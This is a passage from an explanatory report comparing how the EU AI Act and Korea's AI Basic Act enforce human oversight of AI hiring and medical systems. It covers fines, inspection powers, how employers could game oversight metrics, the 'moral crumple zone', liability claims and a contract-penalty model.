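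Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's duties or of Article 26. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. A software company with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000, and a large employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face up to €60 million. The Omnibus extends tailored caps to "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 employees. Each member state decides how far it fines public bodies, so a city council might pay nothing.

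These limits are high compared with what an employer saves by neglecting oversight. At €40 an hour, the 333 hours of review that the one-minute quota avoids would cost about €13,000. Even a €100,000 fine would outweigh that saving if it were more than 13 per cent likely. The weak point in enforcement is therefore proof, because an authority cannot impose any fine unless it can show that the review was inadequate.

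### What the Korean ministry can do

A Korean inspector would start with the operator's published information and its five years of records. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate suspected breaches of the duties for high-impact AI. Officials can inspect premises, examine business records and demand data. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the operator to stop and correct it.

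Article 43 allows fines of up to KRW 30 million (about USD 21,000) when an operator disobeys a corrective order, fails to notify users that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, or, if foreign, fails to appoint a required domestic representative. The ministry can therefore fine an operator for lacking human supervision only if the operator has disobeyed an order to introduce it.

An operator that plans to comply as soon as it receives an order therefore risks no administrative fine for the period before the order, which gives a software company little financial reason to pay for supervision early. An order can still force a company to change a product that all its customers use, so IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* goes a little too far in arguing that the draft decree made the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic. But the ministry considers the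 employer only a user, so it could not order the employer to abandon a quota of 60 applications an hour.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties when the Act took effect. The ministry instead deferred most investigations and all fines.

This grace period, set at a minimum of one year, ends in January 2027, so fines could begin then. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' association, asked the government on 8 December 2026 to extend it. The government had not announced a decision. The federation complains that detailed standards, including the notice on high-impact operators' duties, are still not final, so a company could build its system to provisional criteria and then have to rebuild it. This is a fair objection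 to early fines for technical details, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that has appointed no supervisor, because the Act itself requires one.

### Four measures and how to game them

An inspector could check whether the recruiter's review works by looking at the override rate, the time spent per case, how often the recruiter catches planted errors, and the outcomes of appeals. All four measures can mislead, and a company that knows which one the inspector will check can improve that figure without improving the review.

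A low *override rate* can mean either a careless reviewer or an accurate tool, as the Polish and Spanish records showed. The rate is also easy to inflate. Suppose the employer expects trouble if it is below 4 per cent. The employer could make the tool stricter, so that it also recommends rejecting 400 obviously qualified applicants, and have the recruiter reinstate them. The rate would rise by four percentage points, but the same people would get interviews.

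*Time per case* can prove that a review was impossible, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds did, but an average doesn't show how the reviewer divided the time. A recruiter who spends nine minutes on each of 1,000 applications and less than seven seconds on each of the other 9,000 still averages one minute. The recruiter might be sensibly concentrating on doubtful cases, or might not have read most of the applications. An employer could also lengthen the recorded time by disabling the "confirm" button for a minute, even if the recruiter doesn't spend that minute reviewing the application.

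The *detection of planted errors* comes closest to measuring h, the correct-override rate, but the result depends on who chooses the errors. If a recruiter catches 90 per cent of missing licences and 20 per cent of misjudged career breaks, the employer can report either figure by choosing which errors to plant. It could also raise the score by announcing the test a week ahead. An outsider should therefore choose the cases and include some correct recommendations, to measure how often the recruiter wrongly overrides them.

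*Appeals* reveal real mistakes that affected people noticed. Suppose 475 of 9,500 rejected applicants appeal and the employer reverses 95 rejections, a fifth of the appeals. If every wrongly rejected applicant appealed, 1 per cent of all rejections were wrong. If those who did not appeal had equally good cases, 20 per cent, or 1,900, were wrong. The employer can lower the number of reversals by hiding the appeal form or by giving each appeal to the recruiter who rejected the applicant.

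| Measure | EU AI Act (high-risk duties not yet applicable) | Korean Act, Decree and guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Not required; the logs may allow someone to calculate it | Not required |
| Time per case | Not required; logs for remote biometric identification must record the start and end of each use | Not required |
| Detection of planted errors | Not required; AESIA recommends tests | Not required |
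| Outcomes of appeals | Not required | The guideline recommends an objection procedure, but no count of results |

The supervision checklist in the Korean ministry's guideline has questions on whether the system raises alarms, whether people can pause it and whether someone inspects it regularly. An operator could answer yes to every question without knowing how many errors its supervisor has caught. In the EU, a provider could partly address this problem by requiring the deployer to measure this in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow.

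An inspector could also check for errors without relying on the company's own figures. The inspector could draw 200 confirmed rejections at random and have an independent expert read them without seeing the score or the recruiter's decision. At three minutes each, this would take ten hours. If the expert found ten wrong rejections, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The employer cannot easily prepare for such a check except by tampering with its records, and giving an EU authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. The check works only if the applications still exist, and data protection law may require the employer to delete them once it no longer needs them.

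### The moral crumple zone

When a system's error harms someone, people often blame whoever was closest to the decision, even if that person barely controlled the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

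One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not dispute those mistakes, but points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a difficult moment.

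The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 shows that legal blame can follow the same pattern. The car's automated driving system failed to identify a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its safety culture and its poor supervision of the drivers. The driver could have braked, and so deserved some of the blame. The concept is most useful as a warning to investigators not to stop there, but also to ask who gave one person a monotonous job in which lapses of attention were predictable.

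If a recruiter with a quota of 60 applications an hour fails to oversee an AI system properly, Article 99 of the EU AI Act does not punish the recruiter, since its fines apply to providers, deployers and other organisations. The employer may still dismiss the recruiter and tell the applicant that a trained person made the decision.

Korea's rule that operators must publish the supervisor's name adds to this risk, mainly by exposing that person to public anger. The operator, not the named employee, pays the administrative fines. But Korean criminal law punishes occupational negligence that causes death or injury, and if a medical system harmed a patient, the published name would give investigators an obvious first person to examine. Publication does help outsiders by giving them a contact, and it gives the supervisor a strong argument for demanding more time and the power to stop the system.

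The government could keep most of these benefits at less risk to the individual by letting operators publish a staffed contact point and give the supervisor's name only to the ministry. If the name stays public, the operator should have to publish the supervisor's powers and working hours beside it. Readers could then see that someone who supervises 50 customers' systems for an hour a week has little control.

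### What an injured person can claim in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to transpose it. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump proposes a dangerous dose and a nurse confirms it. To win compensation from the manufacturer, the patient must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

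In this claim, a court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, from August 2028, a pump that gives the nurse no way to reject a dose could trigger that presumption. The manufacturer also owes the patient full compensation even if the nurse's mistake contributed to the injury, though it may recover part of the money from the hospital. This rule works against the moral crumple zone. The manufacturer's best defence is that the pump was safe when an attentive person supervised it, but the court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which could include use by a tired nurse at the end of a shift.

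The directive provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or a lost job opportunity alone does not qualify, so the directive does not help the rejected applicant.

The applicant therefore depends on other laws. Under national fault rules, a claimant generally has to prove that the employer acted wrongly and thereby caused a loss, which is difficult without knowing how the tool or the recruiter worked. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such evidence easier to obtain, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. As Wilson and colleagues point out, the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have benefited from adding a nominal reviewer.

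Discrimination law may offer more, because an applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The EU Court of Justice held in *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. An applicant who can prove damage can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for a breach of the regulation, such as an unlawful fully automated rejection.

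Article 86 of the AI Act can help the applicant gather facts. It covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An honest explanation would have to include whether the recruiter relied mostly on the score. But Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision or compensation.

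The date from which Article 86 applies is open to argument. The Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is not in that chapter, so an applicant could claim that it has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until the classification rules apply on 2 December 2027. An applicant should not rely on Article 86 before that date.

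### Civil claims in Korea

The AI Basic Act has articles on investigations, penalties and administrative fines but none on compensation (list of articles, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), so injured people have to use general law. Article 750 of the Civil Act requires proof of an intentional or negligent unlawful act that caused damage. Article 756 can make an employer pay for harm that its staff cause in their work, so a claimant need not sue a supervisor personally.

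Korea's Product Liability Act could help the patient with the insulin pump, because a pump is a physical product. It is doubtful that the Act covers software sold on its own. The rejected applicant's better option may be the Personal Information Protection Act. An employer breaches that Act if, for example, it refuses without good reason to explain a fully automated rejection. If the breach causes damage, the employer must prove that it was not at fault.

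A breach of the supervision duty could support a negligence claim against the software company, and the company's five years of records might contain the evidence. But the claimant would have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the harm. According to 김's November report, the lawyer Kang Ji-won has criticised the lack of procedures for deciding liability and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

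### Can a contract prove that oversight is real?

A client can also write a penalty into its contract with a supplier. In a model published in September 2026, Bauer examines when such a clause can show that a supplier's human oversight is genuine. The model covers only contracts, so it cannot show whether the fines in Article 99 or the Korean Act are high enough. Bauer runs a compliance firm and discloses this.

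The model starts from the fact that a client cannot see how well a supplier's people would catch the AI's errors. A supplier can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay when an error gets through, because a careless supplier would have to pay more often. Since the client can collect only for errors it can prove, the payment has to exceed the loss. In simplified notation:

required payment as a multiple of the loss = 1 / [p(1 − s)]

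Here p is the basic chance of proving an error, and s is the proportion by which that chance falls when the checker and the system rely on the same AI model and so share its mistakes. If p is 80 per cent and s is 40 per cent, the payment must be about 2.1 times the loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce so large a payment. English courts have allowed one since 2015 if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer makes three main assumptions about how they would treat oversight:

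- Courts enforce either the highest multiple the law allows or only compensation for the actual loss.
- They recognise oversight as a legitimate interest only where the payment that the market expects is large enough to separate careful suppliers from careless ones.
- Cases differ in p and s, so the required multiple differs too.

The second assumption makes the law depend on expectations about the law. If the market expects courts to enforce a multiple of m, the next expected multiple is:

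m′ = 1 + λF(m)

λ is the most that the law allows above compensation, and F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, based on a case in which courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. If the market expects a multiple of 2, the formula gives 2.38, then 3.12 and 3.98, and settles at 4. If it expects 1.5, the next value is 1.03, and the multiple then falls to 1, which is compensation only. The tipping point is about 1.77. If suppliers lost their insurance and could pay only 1.5 times the loss for long enough, the multiple would fall below that point and would not recover when the insurance returned.

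The proof checker Lean has verified the core of this argument, including the step that makes the collapse irreversible. The conclusions therefore depend on whether the assumptions hold, and the one about courts is the most doubtful. Bauer knows of no judgment that treats maintaining human oversight as a legitimate interest, and accepts that one decision rejecting that interest would refute the model for that jurisdiction. Researchers could also test the model on English contracts. If it is right, courts should enforce more than compensation in nearly all clauses of some types and almost none of others.

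Bauer uses values of p between 78 and 85 per cent for work such as audits and radiology, where someone can often establish later that the answer was wrong. In the hiring case, that is rarely possible for a rejection. If p were 10 per cent and s stayed at 40 per cent, the payment would have to be almost 17 times the loss, far above the English limit of 4. Under the model's assumptions, no enforceable clause could then prove that the review of rejections was real.

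The model also leaves out the reviewer's workload, override rate and automation bias. In the model, a supplier with enough at stake will maintain effective oversight. A penalty would give the software company a reason to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but a company can pay for review that looks careful and still catches few errors. Even a clause that worked perfectly would compensate the employer, not the applicant who lost the interview.
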